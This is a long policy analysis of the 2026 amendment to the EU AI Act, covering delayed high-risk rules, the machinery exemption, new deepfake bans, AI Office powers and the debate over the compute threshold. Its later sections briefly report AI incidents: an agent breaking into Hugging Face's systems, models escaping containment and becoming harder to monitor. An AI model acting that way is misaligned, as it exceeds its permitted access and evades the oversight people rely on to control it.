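Under the original Act, AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside certification under one of twelve sets of EU product rules. These rules cover machinery, toys, medical devices and other goods. Manufacturers complained that they had to satisfy two overlapping laws for the same product.

In February 2026 ten governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked for clarity about the AI Act's overlap with machinery law and for more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch. By April, Germany wanted to move the AI requirements for many kinds of product out of the Act and into the laws on those products. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said on 19 April that industrial AI needed more freedom than consumer AI, as reported in Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent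 EU regulation* (2026). Siemens and two industry associations also complained about duplicated rules.

Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain replied in a paper that Germany's plan would bring deregulation rather than simplification. Greece, Latvia, Portugal and Romania supported them, according to tportal's *Njemačka želi ublažiti AI pravila u EU-u, deset država upozorava na deregulaciju*, a Croatian report based on a Politico story. Spain had also signed the February request, so it evidently wanted clearer rules but not an exemption. The ten countries have roughly 29% of the EU's population, too little to block a law on their own.

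The main argument against the German plan was that product laws contained few rules written for AI, so the products would be in a gap between the two systems until lawmakers added some. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Caroli says, for example, that if a doll's built-in chatbot told a child to do something harmful, nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until the EU had updated its toy safety law. Companies active in several sectors might also face a different set of AI rules in each.

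Germany's position had more support in Parliament than in the Council. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), which includes Merz's party, wanted to exempt all twelve sectors. Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator on the amendment, had public doubts about the position he was negotiating for. He accepted that overlapping rules were difficult for companies but warned that moving AI into sectoral law could result in deregulation.

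The 28 April talks failed mainly over this issue. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Trilog-Verhandlungen über gelockerte KI-Regeln gescheitert* that negotiators also disagreed about which body parts the ban on sexual images should cover. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, said it had been flexible. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP, blamed the presidency for refusing a substantial compromise, while the Greens accused the EPP of stalling to get further cuts.

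Merz did not have the support of his whole government. The day before the talks, the parliamentary group of his coalition partner, the Social Democrats, wrote to its colleagues in the European Parliament urging them to oppose the change. The group argued that the plan would create gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

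According to Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Merz personally lobbied other governments and the Commission. By the second round of talks, Germany had won the support of France and Italy, and the three needed only one more government to block the law in the Council. The Council softened its mandate, and the Commission, which had firmly opposed the exemption, began to give way. But only one of the twelve sectors, machinery, left the AI Act's main framework.

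France played a smaller part than it had in 2023. It joined the February request, was not among the ten countries that resisted in April, and backed Germany only near the end. Caroli mentions no separate French demand in the final talks. France's support helped Germany obtain a limited exemption but does not show that France shared Merz's aim of exempting far more of industry.

### Which rules became lighter?

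The largest change delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses in Annex III and by a year for AI in regulated products.

For some systems the delay may turn into a permanent exemption. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt a whole product line. If a company sells its first copy of a CV-sorting program on 1 December 2027, the day before the rules start, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

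Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, told Soares that this gave companies an incentive to release their riskiest systems early. The original Act already contained the exemption, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to use it. The effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. Developers update most software often, so a strict reading of that term would bring many of these systems under the rules fairly soon.

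**Machinery** is now treated separately from other products. Under the original Act, a manufacturer whose robot arm uses an AI system to stop it when a worker comes too close would have had to meet the high-risk requirements directly. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by delegated act. If the Commission is late, or if Parliament or the Council objects to its act, machinery could lack those requirements when other products have to comply.

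The amendment also narrowed the definition of a **safety component**. AI used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, no longer qualifies. Software that adjusts the robot arm's speed to save electricity would normally fall outside the definition. But the European Parliament and Council of the EU added that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety, so the software would be a safety component if a fault could make the arm swing into a worker.

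Smaller changes extended simplified documentation and lower maximum fines to companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but are not yet large. Companies must still support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge. Providers of image and text generators on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to mark their output as artificial. Parliament had wanted the deadline to be a month earlier, and the Commission two months later.

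### Which rules became stricter?

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers video and audio. The Commission's proposal included neither ban. Caroli traces both to the previous winter, when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create millions of sexual deepfakes.

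A provider breaks the rules if it sells a system meant for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and that users could foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce such material. A general image generator with effective filters therefore remains legal, even if someone occasionally gets around them. Someone who uses an AI system professionally breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of creating such material.

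Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe criticised the earlier drafts for not specifying how effective the safeguards had to be. They also warned that checking whether a person had consented could create new privacy risks, according to Soares. The final preamble partly addresses the first criticism by listing possible safeguards, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse and blocking certain requests. It requires systems designed to make intimate images to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, but does not specify how a provider could do this without gathering sensitive data.

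The amendment also gave the AI Office more power over AI systems. When the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office alone now supervises that system. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises, make the company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is almost €7 million for a company with €50 billion in annual turnover.

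The Commission had estimated that its proposal would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could transfer from other work. The final law requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the annual budget, but sets no number. The office could therefore have more to supervise without enough staff.

### What stayed the same for models?

The amendment did not change the articles on the compute threshold, the notification procedure or the duties of model providers, and the Commission kept its power to update the threshold. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk, stayed on their original timetable.

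The amendment did remove the Commission's option to approve the code of practice for model providers through an implementing act, which would have given a committee of national experts a vote. The Commission now assesses the code itself and must take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. Governments gave up a possible vote on how model providers show compliance, but the basic duties stayed the same.

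The amending law probably left the threshold alone because the Commission could already change it without a new law. Reopening Article 51 would also have added a dispute to a negotiation that was short of time.

### Did the amendment go too far or do too little?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin digital-rights group, and several other organisations think the EU should not have reopened the Act at all. In *The AI Omnibus*, they argue that the Commission should have supported the existing law with guidance, resources and timely standards instead of weakening safeguards that had not yet applied. They also fear that the process will become a model for future amendments.

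Critics also objected to the preparation. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Soares reports that at one consultation on AI, all but one of the 11 or 12 participants came from industry. The organisers of one such event asked participants to vote on which provisions were unnecessarily burdensome. Such consultation was a poor way to find out which rules were worth the burden, though its flaws do not prove that the complaints about missing standards were wrong.

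Industry was not satisfied either. The law firm Noerr judged in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the May deal fell short of its aim of promoting innovation. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that companies complained the EU's wider deregulation programme was moving too slowly, while digital-rights groups said it went too far.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo welcomes the ban on intimate images but argues that most of the amendment only bought time. Companies will still struggle if the standards are not ready by December 2027, or if too few certification bodies are qualified to apply several laws at once. Raposo also criticises lawmakers for leaving the compute threshold unchanged, because only a few leading developers can confidently assess whether a model exceeds it.

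That last criticism is weaker than the others, because a company near the threshold has spent millions of dollars on training and usually knows how much computing power it has bought. The Commission can clarify harder cases, such as merged models, in its guidelines.

Both sides are partly right about the high-risk rules. The delay removed protection that people would otherwise have had from August 2026, at least in countries with a working authority, but it did not make the remaining requirements easier to meet. Caroli calls the process a qualified success, mainly because negotiators finished in time and left the core requirements largely intact.

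### How the deadline shaped the deal

The amendment entered into force 250 days after the Commission proposed it, and more than ten months after the Commission opened its call for evidence on the digital package on 16 September 2025. The nine months estimated for a smooth change to the threshold by delegated act include drafting and consultation, so the longer period is the fairer comparison. The original Act took over three years from proposal to entry into force.

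Comparing the AI amendment with the data omnibus, which the Commission proposed on the same day, suggests how much the deadline helped. The data omnibus would change the EU's privacy law and other data rules, but it had no approaching start date. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council agreed on its position only on 21 October 2026. That took 336 days, compared with 114 for the AI amendment. The data proposal is also more controversial, so the deadline cannot explain the whole difference.

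Without a deal, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, before companies had the standards they needed and before many countries had authorities in place. National Law Review advised companies in April to prepare for that date. The deadline put pressure on everyone, especially those who spoke for industry. Merz and the EPP could have lost the delay as well if they had held out for all twelve sectors, which helps explain why they settled for machinery.

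It also put pressure on the left in Parliament, which had made the ban on intimate images its priority and expected governments to defend the rules for products. That plan nearly failed when France and Italy moved towards Germany's position. The left could have lost the ban by refusing any concession on industry, so it too had a reason to accept the exemption for machinery.

A law to change the compute threshold would have no such deadline. If talks failed, the threshold would stay at 10^25 and no company would be newly affected on a particular date, so those who preferred the existing threshold could wait. A government that wanted new duties or exemptions for models would do better to attach them to a law that others needed urgently.

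Reopening the Act would carry a risk, because Parliament and the Council can rewrite the Commission's proposal. In 2026 they added two bans and a change to machinery law, none of which the Commission had proposed. A government that reopened the Act to obtain lighter duties for its AI developers might end up with stricter ones. A delegated act is safer in this respect, since Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject it.

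### When governments accept stricter rules

Governments accepted the two bans easily. The harm was recent and visible, and the ban left ordinary image generators legal if they had adequate safeguards. Few governments had a domestic company to protect. McNamara had said the ban could begin as early as July 2026, while the Council's mandate would have delayed it until about February 2027. The final date was 2 December 2026.

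They were more careful about giving the AI Office exclusive control over systems. National authorities kept responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure, courts and regulated products, and for systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The Commission took over supervising chatbots and large online platforms, many of which belong to American companies. This also saved governments the cost of supervising those systems.

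A lower compute threshold would lack most of these advantages. It would cover models that had not yet caused obvious harm, and some of them might belong to European developers. A serious incident involving a model below 10^25 FLOP could make governments more willing to act, but the Commission could designate that model without waiting for them to agree on a law.

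## What do France and other governments want now, and why?

France and Germany reportedly want a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on European developers. The Commission planned to brief governments on a revision in September 2025. As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25, and there is no public sign of a draft to change it. Since the summer, governments have talked far more about AI incidents and investment.

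### A request, a report and a postponed briefing

France asked the Commission to revise the threshold, along with the criteria and indicators for the upper tier, by 2 August 2025, when the model rules were due to apply. The request appeared in a French government paper of 20 January 2025 on simplifying EU law, described in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). As reported, the request did not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

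The deadline left the Commission little more than six months. A delegated act takes about nine months if everything goes smoothly, so the Commission could have met the date only if Parliament and the Council had both announced early that they would not object.

The direction became public six months later, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 30 July, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. This report, from the regulatory news service MLex, is the only evidence for the claim, and it names no official. The claim is plausible, though, because both governments were asking for lighter AI rules in other areas at the time.

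According to the same report, the Commission intended to present its plans at the AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification programme.

The meeting then moved to 24 October. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*, gives reasons unrelated to the threshold: both an AI strategy for industry and the national authorities that would supervise the Act were late. By then governments were focused mainly on the high-risk rules. MLex's *EU countries asked for input on AI Act's delays, simplification* reports that they were due to debate delays and compliance problems on 23 September.

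It is unclear whether the Commission gave the promised briefing in October. If it had started work on a delegated act straight after that meeting, a new threshold could have applied by July 2026, just before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

### The board meetings of 2026

The AI Board met four times in 2026, and the published accounts of its later meetings do not mention the threshold. In June the Board discussed technological sovereignty, the labelling of AI-generated content and progress in setting up national authorities, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The draft agenda for 17 September listed updates on EU and international policy and a technical briefing on recent AI incidents, according to Reporter.gr's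 *Βρυξέλλες*, a Greek account of a Politico story.

On 18 November the AI Board reviewed new AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Governments also described their experience applying the Act at home.

These accounts are short, so a government could have brought up the threshold without it appearing in them. The board's formal minutes may not show it either, because members agreed at a meeting in March 2025 that the minutes would record a government's position only if that government explicitly asked, according to the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). However, a draft delegated act would have been important, and the Commission would have had little reason to leave it out of its summaries.

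The Commission may be hesitating because it wants to keep the rules predictable. It began enforcing the rules for AI models in August 2026, and a new threshold would change which companies it supervises while its first cases are still open. Developers also plan large training runs months ahead. But if the Commission waits, more models will enter the upper tier, and a later correction would have to be larger.

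The next board meeting is expected in early March 2027, when the board will elect a chair for two years. Until now, the chair has changed every six months with the Council presidency. A longer term might help with changing the threshold, which takes longer than one presidency to go from first draft to entry into force.

### What Mistral stands to gain

Mistral is probably in the upper tier, since Epoch AI lists two of its models above 10^25, though the estimates are uncertain. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would free Mistral from the extra duties for both models.

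These two models would benefit little. The list dates from mid-2025, so the models were probably on the market before August of that year, which would give Mistral until 2 August 2027 to comply. Without delays, a delegated act begun in December 2026 would take effect in September 2027, by which time Mistral would have done most of the work.

Mistral has also voluntarily accepted much of this work by signing the whole code of practice, whereas xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Soares. A company that has already set up the procedures in that chapter would save less by leaving the tier than one starting from nothing.

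A higher threshold matters more for Mistral's next models, but only if they are mid-sized. Arthur Mensch has firmly rejected the idea that Europe should give up on developing the most advanced models, according to Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting. To compete with those models, Mistral may need much larger training runs. At the speed the Commission assumes for H100 chips, 10,000 of them would take almost eight months to reach 10^26 operations, and 40,000 would take about two months. If Mistral trains at that scale to catch up, a threshold of 10^26 will not exempt it.

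Raising the threshold is also a poorly targeted way to help a French company. Of the 23 models that have a published estimate and would leave the tier, 21 belong to other developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A revenue test like California's would favour smaller companies more directly, but the EU would need a new law to introduce one.

The demand is also hard to reconcile with France's argument in 2023 that customers would trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the largest ones. A threshold of 10^26 could create that distinction between Mistral and its biggest rivals. France may now worry more about the cost of the duties than about the loss of trust, which Mistral could limit by continuing to follow the code.

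### Sovereignty and investment

France's larger concern is that Europe depends on foreign AI. That concern grew in June 2026, when the US government cut off all other countries from Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week*, 2026). A company that had built its products on those models could only wait or switch to another supplier.

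Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, according to UA.News' *Dublin Declaration on sovereign AI in the EU presented*. The article also describes Mistral as the only European company that comes close to the leading laboratories. France therefore has few companies to protect if it wants a European supplier that the US government can't cut off.

EU leaders held their first summit discussion devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Afterwards, President Macron called on Europe to invest more, decide faster, act together and support its companies with their first large contracts, according to *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026), an AFP report published by Boursorama. Mensch had told the leaders that Europe had the technology and talent it needed but lacked speed, funding and close coordination. Neither man mentioned the compute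 threshold in the remarks AFP quoted.

That suggests the threshold is a minor part of what France and Mistral want. A higher threshold would save a developer some testing and paperwork, but it would not provide chips, electricity or customers. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has said technological sovereignty needs €500 billion or more in investment. According to a preparatory note for the summit, reported in InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), investors from outside the EU often finance large, risky projects when European investors cannot.

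The Commission does not fully share France's priorities. Jim Hagemann Snabe, its envoy for industrial AI, told the commissioners on 4 September that Europe should focus less on winning the race to develop AI and more on using it. Von der Leyen made a similar argument in her annual speech to Parliament that month. Both statements appear in 24 Chasa's *ЕС ще залага на изкуствен интелект, за да ускори икономическия растеж*, a Bulgarian article based on Politico's reporting.

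This weakens the case for a higher threshold inside the Commission. If most European companies will use models made elsewhere, they benefit from rules that require the developers to test those models and report serious incidents. Sovereignty can therefore be an argument for the upper tier as well as against it, since the Act gives Europe some control over technology it does not own.

### What France accepts

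Since voting for the Act, France has not asked for the model rules to be abolished. In the January 2025 paper, it urged the Commission to finish the code of practice and publish guidelines on the Act's definitions and its overlap with other laws. It wanted a "legislative pause" for the rest of the Commission's term so that companies could learn to apply the existing rules. A new threshold would have been compatible with the pause because it would not have required a new law.

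In the same paper, France asked for one considerable extension of EU law. It wanted the Digital Markets Act to cover the whole AI value chain, from computing to finished applications. The act restricts how the largest technology companies can use their power, for instance to favour their own services. Such rules would mainly bind American companies and could help a challenger like Mistral.

The French government was divided on copyright. The culture ministry is traditionally close to authors and publishers, while the economy ministry promotes start-ups such as Mistral. The paper asked for a balance between trade secrets and the rights of copyright holders when developers summarise their training data. France's official position can therefore hide a compromise between ministries, and its view of the threshold may depend on which ministry is responsible for the issue.

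By November 2025 France no longer insisted on keeping the law unchanged. Collymore reports in *Macron and Merz are calling for a 12-month delay* that Macron announced a joint call with Germany, at a Berlin summit on digital sovereignty, to delay the high-risk rules by a year. Macron said the time should be used to speed up innovation. The delay required the legislature to reopen the Act less than a year after France had asked for a pause in legislation.

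The two leaders' joint call gave political support to a Commission plan that was already almost finished. In July the Commission's spokesperson had promised "no stop the clock" and "no pause", but by 17 November people expected the Commission to propose a year's delay, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*.

### Germany and Italy

Germany's interest in a higher threshold is harder to explain, because Germany has no developer of Mistral's size. It may want to leave room for a future one, or to protect companies that substantially modify a large model and so become its provider. It may also just be supporting France. The German government has worked much harder and more openly on industrial AI, where Siemens and many machinery makers have a direct stake.

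Chancellor Merz's 2026 campaign concerned AI in regulated products, which the compute threshold does not affect. Germany could get everything it wanted there without any change to the upper tier, so it is a less certain ally for France than their joint position of 2025 suggests. If the Commission offered Germany relief for industry and France a higher threshold, the two governments might value the offers differently.

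Italy signed the 2023 paper and moved towards Germany's position on industrial AI in spring 2026, but it has taken no known position on the threshold since the Act passed. Its support would help France in a Council vote, but France cannot count on it because Italy has no company with as much to gain.

### Governments that wanted more time

Support for delaying the high-risk rules extended well beyond France and Germany. In February 2026, the Council of the EU collected comments from 21 governments on a draft of that year's amendment. Denmark approved of fixed new dates and wanted the main aim to remain a limited extension. It also wanted the Commission to publish guidance at least six months before the rules applied, which would make compliance easier without weakening them.

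Ireland preferred fixed extensions too, because companies could plan around them. It asked the other governments to consider a German suggestion to extend the deadline for setting up national supervision, or else to temporarily suspend legal action against governments that missed it. This request concerned the governments' own obligations and would have done little for companies.

Ireland then took over the Council presidency in July. Carolan (2026) reports in *Ireland Targets AI Omnibus, Child Safety in EU Presidency Agenda* that Ireland's programme promised to pursue simplification "intensively" and to seek stronger protection for children online. The programme described simplification as better regulation, not deregulation. Ireland has asked for delay in one part of the law and new restrictions in another.

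### Governments and MEPs that want stronger rules

Before the Dublin summit, Estonia and Finland called for a common European system for responding to serious AI incidents, according to the Slovak news report *EÚ nechce prehrať preteky v umelej inteligencii* (24hod.sk, 2026). This is the clearest recent request by governments for more public action on AI safety. The system would respond to incidents after they happen and would not necessarily place more models in the upper tier.

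In Parliament, Brando Benifei has pressed the Commission to promote global cooperation on AI that includes the United States and China. Two other MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined researchers and campaign groups in an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the model rules fully. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

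The letter's signatories also want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about their models, such as compute and test results, because the upper tier's strictest duties rely on what providers declare. Verification would matter at any threshold, because if the Commission cannot check whether a model used 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations, it will have the same difficulty at 10^26.

Sergey Lagodinsky asked the Commission to begin formal proceedings against governments that do not meet their obligations. In November 2026, more than a year after the deadline, 16 EU governments had still not properly named a national authority for the AI Act. Six had named none and ten had made only a provisional choice, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report drawing on Politico.

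Austria and Slovakia are among the six, although both warned in April that Germany's plan for industrial AI would lead to deregulation. A government can defend strict rules in Brussels and still be slow to apply them at home. This is less of a problem for the upper tier, because the Commission enforces the rules for AI models itself.

### Pressure from the United States

The American government has attacked EU digital law repeatedly, though its reported complaints do not mention the compute threshold. According to Soares, when the Commission announced in summer 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

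According to Reporter.gr, Trump also dismissed warnings about AI itself as a hoax after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September, and he argued that slowing down would put China ahead. The EU could therefore expect little American support for stricter global rules.

Raising the threshold could serve as a concession to Washington, because most of the models that would no longer meet it are American. The Commission could even present the change as a technical update. But if the change were a concession, the Commission would struggle to show that it was made to reflect the state of the art, as Article 51(3) requires, and the European Parliament might object on that ground alone.

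There is no evidence so far that American pressure has stopped the Commission from using the AI Act. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, about safety incidents. Since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU has renewed its efforts to reach a global agreement on AI, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Virkkunen is pursuing this through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

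### The experts' case for revision and the case against raising

According to Bertuzzi, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who is also prominent in warning of its dangers, supported revising the threshold in 2025 and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. His support shows that people can want a new threshold for reasons other than easing the burden on companies. Bertuzzi does not say that Bengio wanted it raised to any particular level.

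The Act already allows rebuttal, but only as an exception and with the burden of proof on the provider, so the proposal makes most sense as a request for a clearer or easier procedure. Suppose the Commission set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and a provider trained a model with 4 × 10^25 that performed far worse than the leading models. With a working rebuttal procedure, the provider could get that model exempted within weeks. The Commission could then set a moderately low threshold, because including a weak model by mistake would do little harm.

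Rebuttal only corrects mistakes where the threshold catches a model it shouldn't. No provider will volunteer a capable model that falls below the threshold, so the Commission has to find and designate it. If the threshold were much higher, the AI Office would spend more of its time searching for such models. This is a strong argument for raising the threshold modestly and making rebuttal easier, rather than raising it to 10^26.

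Supporters of a higher threshold can cite the AI Office's limited staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees, subject to the 2027 budget. But the office could follow Touzet's advice at either threshold.

The strongest argument against raising the threshold is that it might remove models that are causing concern now from the upper tier. Leading developers often keep their training compute secret, and a newer model does not always use more than its predecessor. Epoch AI believes GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, for example. Nobody outside the companies and the Commission can be sure that the models involved in recent incidents would stay in the upper tier with a threshold of 10^26. If they fell below it, the Commission would have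 to designate them one by one.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change any government's position?

The incidents have led the Commission to act but have affected national governments much less. In spring, Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on Mythos, a model the company had held back because it could exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute.

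In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that Europe had responded with silence. The Commission could not yet fine model providers at that point, but this only partly explains its silence, because it was free to comment.

Official statements changed soon afterwards. When enforcement began in August, Virkkunen warned that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale" (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In September she called for global rules and pointed out that EU law already requires companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to assess and limit the risk of losing control of a model.

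That obligation applies only in the upper tier. The Commission has advertised it as something the rest of the world lacks, so shrinking the tier soon afterwards would be awkward.

Virkkunen held a special meeting with the scientific panel on 9 October. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

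Among governments, the proposal by Estonia and Finland is the best evidence of an effect, because it directly addresses serious incidents. Other leaders gave AI safety less attention. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on arriving in Dublin that there were much more important things, meaning the choice of a European representative for peace talks on Ukraine. Macron's message after the summit was about investment and speed, although the leaders had just heard Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, warn that AI could escape human control.

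No government is known to have asked for a lower threshold because of the incidents, and neither France nor Germany has publicly withdrawn its reported wish for a higher one. This is not very surprising, because the known incidents involved leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are probably in the upper tier already. The incidents are a reason to enforce the duties and to be careful about raising the threshold, but they provide little evidence about models below it.

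The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, Belgium, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. That is the next time a change in national positions might become visible.

### Would widening the Act meet resistance?

Some proposals to widen EU rules on AI have met strong resistance and others almost none. The table compares five of them.

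| Proposal | Known supporters | Known resistance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI systems that make intimate images without consent | Spain, Belgium, Ireland, Slovenia and Parliament | Finland, mainly over timing | In force |
| Give the AI Office control over more AI systems | The Commission | Governments kept several sectors for national authorities | In force, with exceptions |
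| Create a common response to serious AI incidents | Estonia and Finland | None known | No decision known |
| Apply the Digital Markets Act to the whole AI value chain | France | None known among governments | No decision known |
| Lower the compute threshold | No government | France and Germany reportedly want it raised | No proposal |

The ban is good evidence that governments do not resist every extension of the Act. Finland objected in February 2026 that new bans would complicate the talks and push the amendment closer to August, when the high-risk rules were due to start. Belgium supported Spain's aim but insisted that it must not delay the rest of the amendment. Neither government defended the systems that the ban would cover.

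In March, MEPs adopted their position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The vote is weaker evidence of support for the ban than the margin suggests, because the text also delayed the high-risk rules, and a member who cared only about the delay would have voted for it too. The result does show that a proposal to widen the Act can pass easily as part of a package that also gives companies relief.

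Governments seem to resist mainly when a rule burdens their own companies. Few had a company to protect from the ban, and France's own proposal on the Digital Markets Act would mostly affect American firms. But Germany fought hard against existing duties for industrial AI because they applied to its manufacturers. By this reasoning, a lower compute threshold would worry France if it covered smaller Mistral models, and would worry any other government whose developers were approaching the new threshold.

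Most governments have no such developer and might not care much whether the threshold is lowered. This is untested, because the Commission has never proposed lowering it. If France did resist, it would probably do so in private conversations before a draft existed. At that stage there is no vote, and the minutes record a national position only on request.
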